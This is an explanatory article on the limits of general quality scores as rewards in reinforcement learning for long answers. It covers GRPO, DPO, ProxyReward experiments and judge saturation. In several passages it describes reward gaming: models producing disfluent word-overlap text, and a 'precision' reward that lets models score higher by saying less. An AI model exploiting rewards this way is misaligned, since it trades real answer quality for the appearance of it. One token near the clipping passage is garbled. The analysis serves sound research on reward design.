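# Limits of general quality scores as rewards for long-form generation

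## How a quality score trains a model that writes long answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and picks one. Developers first fit these probabilities to a very large body of text, then adjust them so that the model's answers suit their readers. Much of this adjustment is done by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and a training algorithm shifts the probabilities to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

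For answers of several paragraphs, a person or a second language model usually scores the whole text. If the judge follows the same instructions for every question ("rate accuracy, coherence and comprehensiveness from 1 to 10"), the result is a general quality score. Such a score is easy to produce and works for any question. But a fluent, shallow answer may score as high as an accurate and complete one, and training then does not favour the better answer.

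### Why a long answer has no answer key

Some questions have answers that a program can check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program compares the model's final answer with a stored solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs test cases. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A reward of 0 or 1 is crude and ignores how the model reached its answer, but when the checker works, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

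The training data released with *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a chemistry question that asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. It also asks for the reasoning and for examples of how emulsifiers change solubility, but the stored reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. A checker that compared only the verdicts would pass an answer that names ethanol and gets all the chemistry wrong. A program can't check most of what the question asks for by matching it to a reference. *Grad2Reward* (2026) makes the same point about medical consultation and creative writing. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) makes it about long texts in general, which contain too much information for any one text to serve as the standard answer.

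Matching against a reference text is still possible, and researchers tried it first. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how early work rewarded models for sharing words with a human-written reference, and how the models learned to produce disfluent text that shared a lot of words. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, ran a modern version. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to maximise its word overlap with reference answers, then had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5 on a mix of three long-answer datasets. The average fell from 3.21 before training to 2.62 after. (GPT-4's rating is an overall quality judgement too, so this is one imperfect measure grading another, but a drop that size is hard to explain away.)

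### From sampled answers to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. In each round, the policy receives a batch of questions and writes several answers to each, which differ because the choice of each token involves chance. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64 answers per question, Gunjal and colleagues used 16, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used eight in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, and Li and colleagues used four. Each answer then receives a score. The algorithm calculates how much better or worse each answer did than a baseline, which is called the advantage, and changes the policy's weights to make the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse ones less so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says a run usually repeats this process for thousands or even millions of batches.

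Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too abruptly. Clipping limits each update: once a good answer has become more probable by a set factor, say 20 per cent, the algorithm stops raising its probability until it has fresh samples. A後 penalty also discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen copy of the model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because a learned reward, such as a quality score, is reliable only on text like the text it learned from.

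In this loop, the policy learns only from its own attempts and is never shown a correct answer. If none of the sixteen answers mentions a drug interaction, even an accurate score cannot reward mentioning it in that round.

### Where the score comes from

The oldest of the three common sources is a reward model, a model trained on people's judgements to output a score for an answer. Annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer *i* a hidden score *r<sub>i</sub>* and sets the probability that a person prefers *i* to *j* at

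$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers one over the other is one half. If their scores differ by 1, the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is about 0.73, and if they differ by 2, it is about 0.88. Lambert explains that in practice developers take a language model, change it to output a single number, and train it to score the answers people chose higher than the ones they rejected.

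The preference record doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so it is the same whether someone preferred an answer for its clean layout or because the other one contained an error. It often omits the strength of the preference too. Where annotators rate answers from 1 to 5, the most common practice is to reduce the ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer, which makes 5 against 2 and 4 against 3 identical training examples. Meta used the size of the gap for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. Some reward models learn to predict ratings directly instead of learning from comparisons, including one by Li and colleagues with only 150 million parameters.

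A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate or compare answers, so it needs no training of its own. In the simplest setup that Gunjal and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini rates an answer to a question from 1 to 10, and a script rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. Under a widely copied prompt for comparing two answers, which Lambert reprints, the judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then return one verdict. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh an error against a gain in depth, so the judge decides.

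The remaining source is a list of criteria written for the question, and a judge checks the answer against each criterion separately. In Gunjal and colleagues' data, one medical question is how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. Its criteria include applying the right formula (weight 5), recommending about 150 milliequivalents (weight 5) and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first (weight 4). Zhang and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, subtract for any listed mistakes it makes, and divide by the highest possible total.

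### Two ways of using the score

All three sources deliver one number per answer, and the training algorithm sees nothing else. *DeepSeekMath* introduced what is now a very common way of using that number, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Earlier methods trained a second model, often as large as the policy, to predict how well the policy should expect to do on each question. GRPO saves the memory by using the other answers to the same question as the yardstick. If a question has *G* answers with rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>G</sub>*, the advantage of answer *i* is

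$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a judge marks four answers 9, 7, 7 and 5. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. Subtracting the mean from each mark and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A harsher judge that gave 7, 5, 5 and 3 would produce the same advantages.

When a judge gives four answers 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, dividing by the standard deviation stretches the gaps of a tenth of a point to the same size as gaps of two points. If those small gaps are noise, the policy gets a full-strength push in a random direction. Lambert discusses a variant that leaves out the division, which avoids this but also weakens the signal from hard problems where only one or two answers succeed. When all four scores are identical, each score minus the mean is zero. *OR Else* (2026) spells out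 the small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero, but the policy still learns nothing from the scores on that question.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, works on pairs. Each training example is a question with a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a dispreferred answer *y<sub>l</sub>*. In the original recipe a person looks at two sampled answers and picks one. A developer who already has scores can take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from a larger batch and throw the rest away. Training then minimises

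$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability the policy gives an answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability the frozen copy gives it, σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the frozen copy. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues call the method free of reinforcement learning because the policy does not have to write new answers during training, though the method has the same objective as reinforcement learning. Each pair records only which answer scored higher, so marks of 9 and 5 give the same pair as marks of 7.1 and 6.9.

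In both GRPO and DPO, then, only differences between answers to the same question count. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy stays the same if you add to any reward an amount that depends on the question but not on the answer. The best policy weights each answer by its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, so adding 3 points to every answer to one question multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

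A judge can therefore be generous to every answer without doing harm, but putting two answers to the same question in the wrong order does harm, whatever the judge's average mark. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this. Because absolute marks for complicated answers are hard to keep consistent, the judge compares the answers to each question with one another over several rounds, and the results are used as the reward.

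### Accuracy, coverage and grounding

Whether answers are ranked in the wrong order depends on what makes an answer good, and for factual questions at least three properties matter. Suppose the question is why the Moon has phases, how long the cycle takes, and why eclipses don't happen every month. A full answer needs four points: sunlight falls on half of the Moon, we see more or less of that half as the Moon orbits the Earth, the cycle takes about 29.5 days, and the Moon's orbit is tilted by about five degrees, so the Moon usually misses the Earth's shadow.

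A short answer makes only the first two of the four points, while a long answer makes all four but adds the common misconception that the dark part of a half moon is the Earth's shadow.

Accuracy is the share of an answer's claims that are true. The short answer makes two claims, both true, and scores 100 per cent. The long answer makes five claims, four of them true, and scores 80 per cent. Coverage is the share of the question's required content that the answer includes. The short answer scores 50 per cent and the long one 100. The two shares have different denominators, which causes a problem because a model can raise its accuracy just by claiming less and can often raise its coverage by claiming more.

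A claim is grounded if the document supplied with the question supports it or, when there is no document, if reliable outside knowledge does. Suppose the question comes with an encyclopaedia page that explains the phases and the 29.5 days but does not mention eclipses. The long answer's point about the tilted orbit is true, but the page does not support it, so only three of the answer's five claims are grounded in the page. A grounded claim can also be false, because the page may contain a mistake that the answer repeats.

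Grounding in a document seems harder to check than it sounds, even with the source available. Gehrmann reports that, in a large collection of human judgements on whether a summary is attributable to its source article, raters agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Language models prompted with the raters' instructions did worse than a model fine-tuned for the task.

A general quality score has to combine all of this into one number. Suppose a judge gives the short Moon answer 6 and the long one 8. If those are the only two answers in the group, their GRPO advantages are −1 and +1, and *DeepSeekMath* applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. The false sentence about the Earth's shadow therefore becomes more probable along with the four true ones. One such update may do little harm. If answers containing that sentence usually score below answers that leave it out, later updates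 will make it less probable again. If the judge misses the error or doesn't lower the score for it, later updates won't correct it.

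## What makes an assessment general, and a direct test of it

A judge can miss the false sentence in the Moon answer for several reasons, but researchers tend to describe them all by calling the assessment general, coarse or holistic. They mean different things by these words. *ACE-RL* (2025), a method for training models on long writing tasks, uses "coarse-grained" for qualities that every task shares, such as relevance, coherence and helpfulness. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), another method for long writing, uses "holistic" for a single reward model of overall writing quality. Zhang and colleagues use the "granularity" of a verdict to mean the number of steps on the scale.

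Four features make an assessment general: the same criteria for every question, one number for the whole answer, judgement by reading alone without checking facts, and a scale with few usable steps. Any of them can hide the difference between a good answer and a bad one, and removing one leaves the others in place.

### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale and how to store a loaf. A fluent answer might be: "Fresh bread is a joy, and a little care will keep it that way. Bread goes stale because it slowly loses moisture to the air. Wrap your loaf well, keep it in the fridge, and enjoy it all week."

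A plain answer might read: "Bread goes stale mostly because of changes in its starch, not because it dries out. Baking breaks up the crystals in the starch. They form again as the loaf cools and sits, which makes the crumb firm even in a sealed bag. This happens fastest at fridge temperature and nearly stops in the freezer. Heating a stale slice softens it for a while." This answer is correct, while the fluent one gets the main cause wrong and recommends the fridge, where bread stales fastest.

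If the judge's criteria are relevance, coherence and helpfulness, both answers pass. None of those criteria covers starch or fridges, so the judge has to work out what a complete answer contains, and an answer with one cause and one tip looks complete. A criterion written for this question, such as "warns against the fridge", distinguishes the two answers.

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) compared general and specific criteria on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Judges from the Qwen family of open models scored a physician's answer and a bad one using no criteria, five fixed headings (accuracy, completeness and so on), 37 criteria shared by many questions, or criteria written for the question. They scored the physician's answer higher most often when they used the question's own criteria. They often judged that both answers met the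 broader criteria, which produced many ties. The test favours specific criteria, though, because Dhole produced the bad answers by telling a model to satisfy criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. Those answers were almost bound to miss the criteria for the question asked.

Now suppose the judge does detect the difference in content, and scores clarity and content separately. The fluent answer gets 10 for clarity and 4 for content, and the plain one gets 5 and 9. Both average 7, so GRPO treats them as equally good. Criteria written for the question don't remove this problem, because a checklist total is also one number, and an answer that recommends the fridge can earn the lost points back on other items.

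A judge that only reads the answer can check the claim about the fridge only against its own memory. Many people believe that the fridge keeps bread fresh, and a model trained on their writing may have learned the same belief. It would then mark the plain answer down as wrong. A question-specific checklist fails in the same way if its author shares the belief and lists "recommends refrigeration" as a requirement. Somebody has to look up the claim to catch the error. *LongWriter-Zero* acknowledges this limit. Its reward model covers fluency, coherence and helpfulness, and its training works well for long writing, but the reward does not attempt to cover detailed factual accuracy.

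The last feature is the scale. A judge using a ten-point scale may give nearly every tidy answer an 8, so the two bread answers tie or differ only by noise.

This is the easiest of the four features to isolate. Zhang and colleagues did so by changing only the scale the judge used for each question-specific criterion, either true/false or 0 to 10. They trained two small Qwen models with two different judges and tested them on four sets of medical and scientific questions. The finer scale did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. It also reduced the share of tied rewards in all eight training settings. Most gains were small. The largest with the stronger judge took Qwen3-1.7B from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, and several others were no bigger than the spread between repeated runs. The individual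 verdicts did not improve. With GPT-OSS-20B, the 0-to-10 marks matched the verdicts of stronger models less often than the true/false marks did, so the finer scale seems to have helped by breaking ties rather than by making the judge more accurate.

A scale with more points doesn't guarantee more usable steps, however. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the scores one model gives to the same items on different scales. If changing the scale only rescaled the model's judgements, these scores would agree almost perfectly. They agreed fairly well on tasks with objective criteria, but much less on two benchmarks of open-ended quality, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, especially when the judge was weaker. So a new scale can change the judgement itself on the kind of task where developers need a quality score.

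### ProxyReward and its rival

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reward to Targeted Reward*, make the direct claim that general assessments, used as rewards, limit accuracy. They built an alternative called ProxyReward and trained the same models on both. (A preprint from June 2025, *From General to Targeted Rewards*, reports the same experiment with fewer checks on the result.)

They chose 40 subject areas by hand, including computer science, history and games, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 9,271 questions that need long answers. The same model then wrote 156,506 statements to check, about 17 per question, with the expected verdict for each. One example question is about ways of turning sentences into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and one of the statements to check is that a system called SBERT "relies on siamese and triplet network architectures". The expected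 verdict is nearly always "true", since a good answer would seldom need to contain a false statement.

To score an answer, GPT-4o-mini reads the answer and one of the statements, and decides whether the statement is true, false or not mentioned *according to the answer*. Its instructions forbid it to use outside knowledge. If a question has *l* checks, â<sub>j</sub> is the expected verdict on check *j* and a′<sub>j</sub> is the verdict GPT-4o-mini reaches from the answer *y*, the reward is the share that match:

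$$S(y) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}\left[a'_j = \hat a_j\right]$$

The bread question could have four checks, all with the expected verdict "true": starch crystals cause most staling, bread goes stale even in a sealed bag, refrigeration speeds up staling, and reheating softens a stale slice. The plain answer matches all four and scores 1, while the fluent answer matches none and scores 0.

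The fluent answer would also score 0 if its writer deleted the advice about the fridge. GPT-4o-mini would then return "not mentioned" instead of "false", and neither matches "true", so a false claim gets the same score as an omission. If the plain answer ended with the sentence "Sourdough never goes stale", it would still score 1, because no check covers sourdough. The reward is question-specific, but it doesn't involve looking up facts either. It relies only on the list of expected verdicts, which GPT-4o-mini wrote from memory.

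This reward was compared with one from a more ordinary judge. GPT-4o-mini received the question and the answer, with no checks, and rated the answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness. The prompt doesn't specify whether to give one mark or four, or how to combine them, though the training needs a single number. The factuality instruction was to "check for the presence of verifiable facts and data", but claims that can be checked can still be false. The accuracy instruction does mention correct information. The prompt also included instructions to be strict, use the full scale, and keep marks of 9 and 10 for exemplary answers.

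Guo and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. They favoured questions where the scores varied most, so that easy questions would not fill the training set, and dropped questions that produced conflicting preferences. For ProxyReward they ran a second round, in which the first-round model wrote new answers and served as DPO's frozen reference model.

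### Results on ProxyQA

The test was ProxyQA (Tan and Guo, 2024), a benchmark of 100 questions built on the same idea. Each question has its own checks, 15.5 on average, and the score is the percentage of checks that match. GPT-4o did the grading in this test.

| Model | Before training | After ProxyReward, round 1 | After ProxyReward, round 2 | After the general judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.30 ± 0.27 | 22.10 ± 0.25 | 21.54 ± 0.90 | 12.88 ± 0.35 |
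| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.00 ± 0.29 | 27.58 ± 0.33 | 28.54 ± 0.32 | 16.69 ± 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.37 ± 0.12 | 33.23 ± 0.45 | 35.07 ± 0.10 | 25.73 ± 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.49 ± 0.18 | 19.97 ± 0.32 | 20.08 ± 0.41 | 11.84 ± 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.16 ± 0.32 | 26.96 ± 0.30 | 28.59 ± 0.32 | 21.16 ± 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.02 ± 0.11 | 29.38 ± 0.24 | 30.11 ± 0.57 | 23.43 ± 0.33 |

All six models got worse after training on the general judge and better after training on ProxyReward. The drops range from 1.59 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 10.31 for Qwen2.5-3B, and for most models they are larger than the gains. Guo and colleagues computed the ± figures from three rounds of answering and grading with the same trained model, so the figures don't include variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain drops in all six models.

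Guo and colleagues misreport part of this table. They put ProxyReward's gains over the judge on the three Llama models at 1.59, 3.43 and 5.09 points, but those are the gains over the untrained models. *From General to Targeted Rewards* takes the judge's scores from the wrong column, listing 18.49, 25.16 and 25.02, which are the scores before training. Recomputed from the table, using round 2 as the paper does for Llama, the gains over the judge are 8.24, 7.43 and 6.68 points, or about 70, 35 and 29 per cent, so the error understates ProxyReward's advantage.

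The headline improvement of "20%" is relative to each model's starting score, and it holds only for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The other four models improved by 6 to 14 per cent, and no model gained much more than five points.

Guo and colleagues base their claim to beat GPT-4-Turbo on a score of 35.07 against 33.94. They graded with GPT-4o, but the 33.94 comes from Tan and Guo, who averaged the scores of two other graders, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. The choice of grader can change a score by more than this gap. Those two graders gave 18.54 and 21.99 to the same reports by Vicuna-13B, an older open model. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote and applied the training checks, scored 37.57.

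### What a ProxyQA score measures

ProxyReward's training reward and the ProxyQA score are nearly the same measurement. Their grading instructions match almost word for word, except that ProxyReward also has the grader explain its verdict. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write their training questions, they gave it an example question about three ways of splitting up the training of a large model. Tan and Guo use the same question to illustrate the benchmark. The comparison is therefore between a model trained on something very close to the test and a model trained on something else, so it is unsurprising that the first did better.

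ProxyReward's gains are still informative because people wrote the benchmark's checks, while a model wrote the training checks. Improvement on one kind doesn't always carry over to the other. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) reports a test on HealthBench in which researchers revised answers until they passed criteria written by Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The revised answers did no better on the physicians' criteria, even though the two sets of criteria overlapped in meaning and their scores correlated. Making answers worse on one set, however, tended to lower their scores on the other. Given these findings, ProxyReward's gain of a few points on human-written checks is a real result, though the similar form of the checks must have helped.

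It is harder to say that the models became more accurate. Tan and Guo describe their benchmark as a measure of coverage and informativeness, and say that its checks cannot measure hallucination, the invention of false content. Guo and colleagues report the same number as accuracy, but it is the grader's accuracy, meaning how often a reader who knows only the answer reaches the expected verdict. As a measure of the answers themselves, it is close to coverage. A score of 18.30 for Qwen2.5-1.5B means that its answers supply about a fifth of the listed points, but it doesn't measure how many of the answers' other claims are true.

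Length alone does not produce a high score. Tan and Guo found that LLaMA2-13B, a base model without instruction training, wrote about 1,900 words per report and scored 4.11, while GPT-4-Turbo wrote about 1,000 and scored 33.94. But a model that writes more *relevant* claims will tend to match more checks, and the false claims it adds mostly don't lower its score.

The same goes for the losses. Training on the general judge made six models supply less of what the checks look for. ProxyReward's closeness to the test can't explain this drop, because the drop is measured from the models' own starting points. The models may also have made more false claims, or they may equally have become briefer and more careful, like the short Moon answer. Guo and colleagues did not check the answers claim by claim, so their experiment can't distinguish the two. If accuracy means the share of claims that are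 true, the claim that general assessments limit accuracy remains untested.

One test used a benchmark of short factual questions instead of ProxyQA. Qwen2.5-7B with ProxyReward reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) of 47.34, against 44.70 for the best prompting method. The comparison did not include a judge-trained model.

### Why the judge-trained models got worse

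The scores that each reward gave to the training answers offer some clues. The table below has the average mark of the lowest- and highest-scoring answers, the average over all answers, and the standard deviation, all out of 100. (The published table prints the spread for Qwen2.5-3B as ±0.04 beside an average of 99.02. The variances in the preprint show that the ± figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, so ±0.04 is about 4 points.)

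| Reward | Model | Lowest | Highest | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.53 | 80.98 | 73.00 | 8 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 78.88 | 99.92 | 99.02 | 4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.22 | 77.58 | 62.42 | 11 |
| ProxyReward, "precision" | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.35 | 99.24 | 82.80 | 24 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.87 | 99.24 | 84.90 | 20 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 99.92 | 84.18 | 24 |
| ProxyReward, "accuracy" | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.70 | 63.53 | 37.94 | 12 |
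| | Qwen2.5-3B | 27.77 | 70.05 | 49.12 | 12 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.19 | 72.57 | 50.65 | 12 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 34.45 | 62.01 | 48.02 | 8 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.58 | 53.51 | 23.34 | 12 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.52 | 62.54 | 30.84 | 15 |

The judge gave Qwen2.5-3B an average score of 99.02, although the judge's prompt reserved the top marks for exemplary answers and the model scored 27.00 on ProxyQA. Nearly every answer must have received the maximum. This bunching of scores, called saturation, leaves very little to learn from, and Qwen2.5-3B also lost the most in training.

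Saturation can't be the whole explanation, though. The judge's scores averaged 62.42 for Qwen2.5-7B with a spread of 11, close to ProxyReward's 12, yet Qwen2.5-7B still lost 6.64 points. The judge's scores varied between answers, but they weren't higher for answers that covered more.

The judge also marked the 7B model lower than the 1.5B one, which probably means little.

ProxyReward shows the same pattern. It gave Llama-3.2-1B a higher average score than either of the larger Llama models, while ProxyQA ranks it last of the three. This does no harm by itself, because only score differences within a question count.

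The "precision" rows are the most awkward result for the claim. They come from a variant that used the same question-specific checks but turned them into a reward differently, and this is how the trained models did on ProxyQA:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.30 | 27.00 | 32.37 |
| General judge | 12.88 | 16.69 | 25.73 |
| ProxyReward, "precision" | 12.57 | 17.49 | 25.67 |
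| ProxyReward, "accuracy", round 2 | 21.54 | 28.54 | 35.07 |

The precision variant hurt every model as much as the general judge did, to within a point. Guo and colleagues don't define precision, but it would usually mean the share of correct verdicts among only the checks an answer addresses. That fits the average rewards, which are above 80 under precision and between 38 and 51 under accuracy, as they would be if answers addressed about half of the checks and got most of those right. Under this reading, an answer to the bread question that mentions only reheating scores 1 out of 1. A model can therefore earn a high reward by saying less, which lowers its ProxyQA score.

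So a reward can be specific to the question and still lower coverage if it gives no credit for coverage. Perhaps the general judge failed for the same reason. Or five passes of DPO on almost any reward unrelated to coverage may degrade these models by a similar amount. A run with randomly assigned preferences would help to settle this. The closest is a run on Llama-3.1-8B in which Guo and colleagues replaced their selection of training data with random selection. It scored 24.71, just under the untrained model's 25.02, but they don't make clear whether they chose the questions or the answer pairs at random.

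The number of checks matters too. With a single check per question, Llama-3.1-8B ended up below its starting point. With eight it improved, and with the full set it reached 29.38. A single check is fully question-specific, but it allows only two scores, 0 and 1, and rewards only one of the many points a long answer should contain. The full ProxyReward differs from the general judge in its criteria, its number of separate verdicts and its number of usable reward levels, so the gain in this experiment cannot be attributed to any one of them.

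### Agreement with human readers

Guo and colleagues also compared both rewards with human judgments. They took 10 of their questions, had Qwen2.5-1.5B write two answers to each, and asked three experts in AI which answer was better. ProxyReward agreed with the majority on 80 per cent of the questions, and the general judge did so on 50 per cent.

That is eight questions against five. Someone tossing a coin would match the experts on at least eight out of ten about 5 per cent of the time, and on five or more well over half the time. The result leans towards ProxyReward, but a difference of three questions is weak evidence. Ties could also matter, because a judge scoring on a ten-point scale will often give two answers the same score, and Guo and colleagues don't explain how they counted them.

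Tan and Guo had earlier found something similar with a little more data. They compared 20 reports by GPT-4-Turbo and New Bing, a chatbot with web search, using human experts, their own checks and two general GPT judges. The general judges used a 0-to-5 scale with the same wording for every question. The checks agreed with the human votes 66 per cent of the time, and the two judges 45 and 44 per cent, no better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo came out ahead more often with the judges, and New Bing with the experts and the checks.

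But the human raters in that study were instructed to rate *knowledge coverage*, so they would naturally agree with a checklist that also measures coverage. The raters agreed with one another only 52 per cent of the time.

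## When scores bunch together and stop ranking answers

In the ProxyReward experiment, the general judge's scores for one model were saturated, averaging 99 out of 100. Saturated scores don't always tie, and small differences between them can still change the policy a lot, possibly in the wrong direction.

### Equal scores and nearly equal scores

When a judge gives all eight answers to a question the same score, the policy gets no guidance on that question unless the reward has some other component.

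Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, use a reward that does. They train a model to write plans, and a second, frozen model follows each plan to solve a maths or coding problem. Let *e* be the checker's verdict on the solution, *s* the quality score (from 0 to 1) that a reward model gives the plan, *p* the frozen model's success rate with the plan, and *p*<sub>0</sub> its success rate without one. The reward is

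$$R = 0.5\,e + 0.5\,s\,(p - p_0)$$

Suppose the quality score *s* is 0.9 for every plan, so it cannot distinguish between them. The term *p*<sub>0</sub> is the same for all plans to a problem, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Only *e* and *p* can still separate the plans, and both depend on whether the frozen model succeeded. A constant quality score does limited damage here because the checker still ranks the plans. Essays have no checker, so a constant score leaves no way to rank them.

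If seven of the eight answers get 9 and one gets 8, the mean is 8.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each 9 gets an advantage of +0.38, and the 8 gets −2.65. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the low answer would still get −2.65 if it had scored 8.99. In general, when one answer in a group of *G* scores below the rest and the rest are tied, it gets −√(*G*−1) however small the gap, so in a group of 16 it gets −3.87.

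Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *GRRM*, a study of machine translation, that saturation shrinks the advantages. Under the standard formula, this happens only when all the scores tie. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages shrink gradually as the scores converge. For example, when seven of eight answers score 9, the eighth gets an advantage of −0.875 if it scores 8 and −0.00875 if it scores 8.99.

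Whether the strong push is good depends on why the answer got its 8. If it was the only answer that told readers to keep bread in the fridge, a developer would want the −2.65. Suppose instead that all eight answers are equally good, and the judge randomly gives a good answer 8 instead of 9 one time in ten. All eight would get a 9 in only 43 per cent of groups, and in almost all of the rest, the policy would move away from some answers for no reason. These random pushes partly cancel over many batches, but a judge that always takes off a point for, say, a missing introduction pushes the same way every time.

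So a judge can train a model well even if all its marks lie between 8.9 and 9.0, as long as the hundredths follow quality. Marks that use the whole scale can still train it badly if they don't follow quality. The seven tied answers are also a problem because they all get +0.38, including any with errors that the judge missed.

### How often judges give the top mark

Translations are mostly shorter than long-form answers, but a sentence can have many good translations, and developers use judges to score them in the same way. Yang and colleagues measured how often two strong judges gave translations the highest possible mark on seven test sets. Each judge marked the translations of a sentence one at a time, then together in groups of two to four. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the top mark to between 28 and 64 per cent of translations when marking singly, depending on the test set, and to between 22 and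 40 per cent when marking in groups. For DeepSeek-R1, the ranges were 19 to 47 per cent singly and 3 to 13 per cent in groups.

If 64 per cent of translations get the top mark and the marks are independent, all four translations in a group would get it about 17 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an easy sentence tends to produce four good translations. Yang and colleagues found that professional human ratings of randomly chosen translations often clustered near the top of the scale too, so they built their test groups to include the highest- and lowest-rated translation of each sentence. Those groups are easier to rank than the ones in training, where all the answers come from the same model.

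Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, found that hallucination scores bunched near the maximum when they were choosing a model to write summaries for the software company ServiceNow. A judge scored eight models' summaries of 445 contracts for faithfulness, completeness, understandability and hallucination, with a high hallucination score meaning little invented content. All eight models' average hallucination scores rounded to 1.00 out of 1, and the best and worst differed by 0.00225. On three public collections of long documents, scored from 1 to 10, five models all averaged at least 9.97 for hallucination. If the scores were whole numbers, about 97 per cent or more of the summaries got a 10. If a policy's answers got a 10 that often, all eight answers would tie in roughly 80 per cent of groups, again assuming independence.

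Fahimi and colleagues conclude that holistic scores no longer separate the models. Their figures support this for hallucination but much less for completeness. As an alternative, they had GPT-4.1 list the facts, questions and entities in each contract, then check which of them each summary kept. On one of the resulting measures, the share of the entities' listed attributes that a summary preserves, the models ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, while the judge's completeness scores ranged only from 0.71 to 0.89. Despite the narrower range, the completeness scores ranked the models much as the attribute measure did. Both put GPT-4.1-mini first and GPT-4o last, with the other six models in nearly the same order.

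The hallucination scores may also be partly right. A fact-by-fact check found that at least 95 per cent of the facts in every model's contract summaries were faithful to the source. If the models invent very little, a good judge should give them all high scores. Fahimi and colleagues had no human preferences to test either kind of score against, so the wider range of their own measures isn't evidence that those measures pick the better summary.

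Scores can also spread out for bad reasons. When Fahimi and colleagues asked five models to compress several related documents into 100 words, overall scores fell from 9.1–9.4 to 4.2–6.8, and hallucination scores fell by about five points on average. They attributed this to the judge treating details dropped to meet the limit as unsupported claims. The model that broke the word limit most often got the highest overall score. The scores were no longer bunched together, but a policy trained on them would learn to ignore the limit.

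Another way to get a finer score is to run the judge many times and average its ratings. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with research-level mathematics in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. Each problem had nine solutions written by language models and checked by hand, typically four correct and five wrong. Four judges, two Qwen models and two OpenAI GPT-OSS models, each rated every solution 64 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Averaging 64 ratings should leave few exact ties, but the judges' AUC (the chance that a correct solution outscores a wrong one) was only between 66 and 71 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Averaging reduces a judge's random errors but doesn't correct the mistakes it makes every time.

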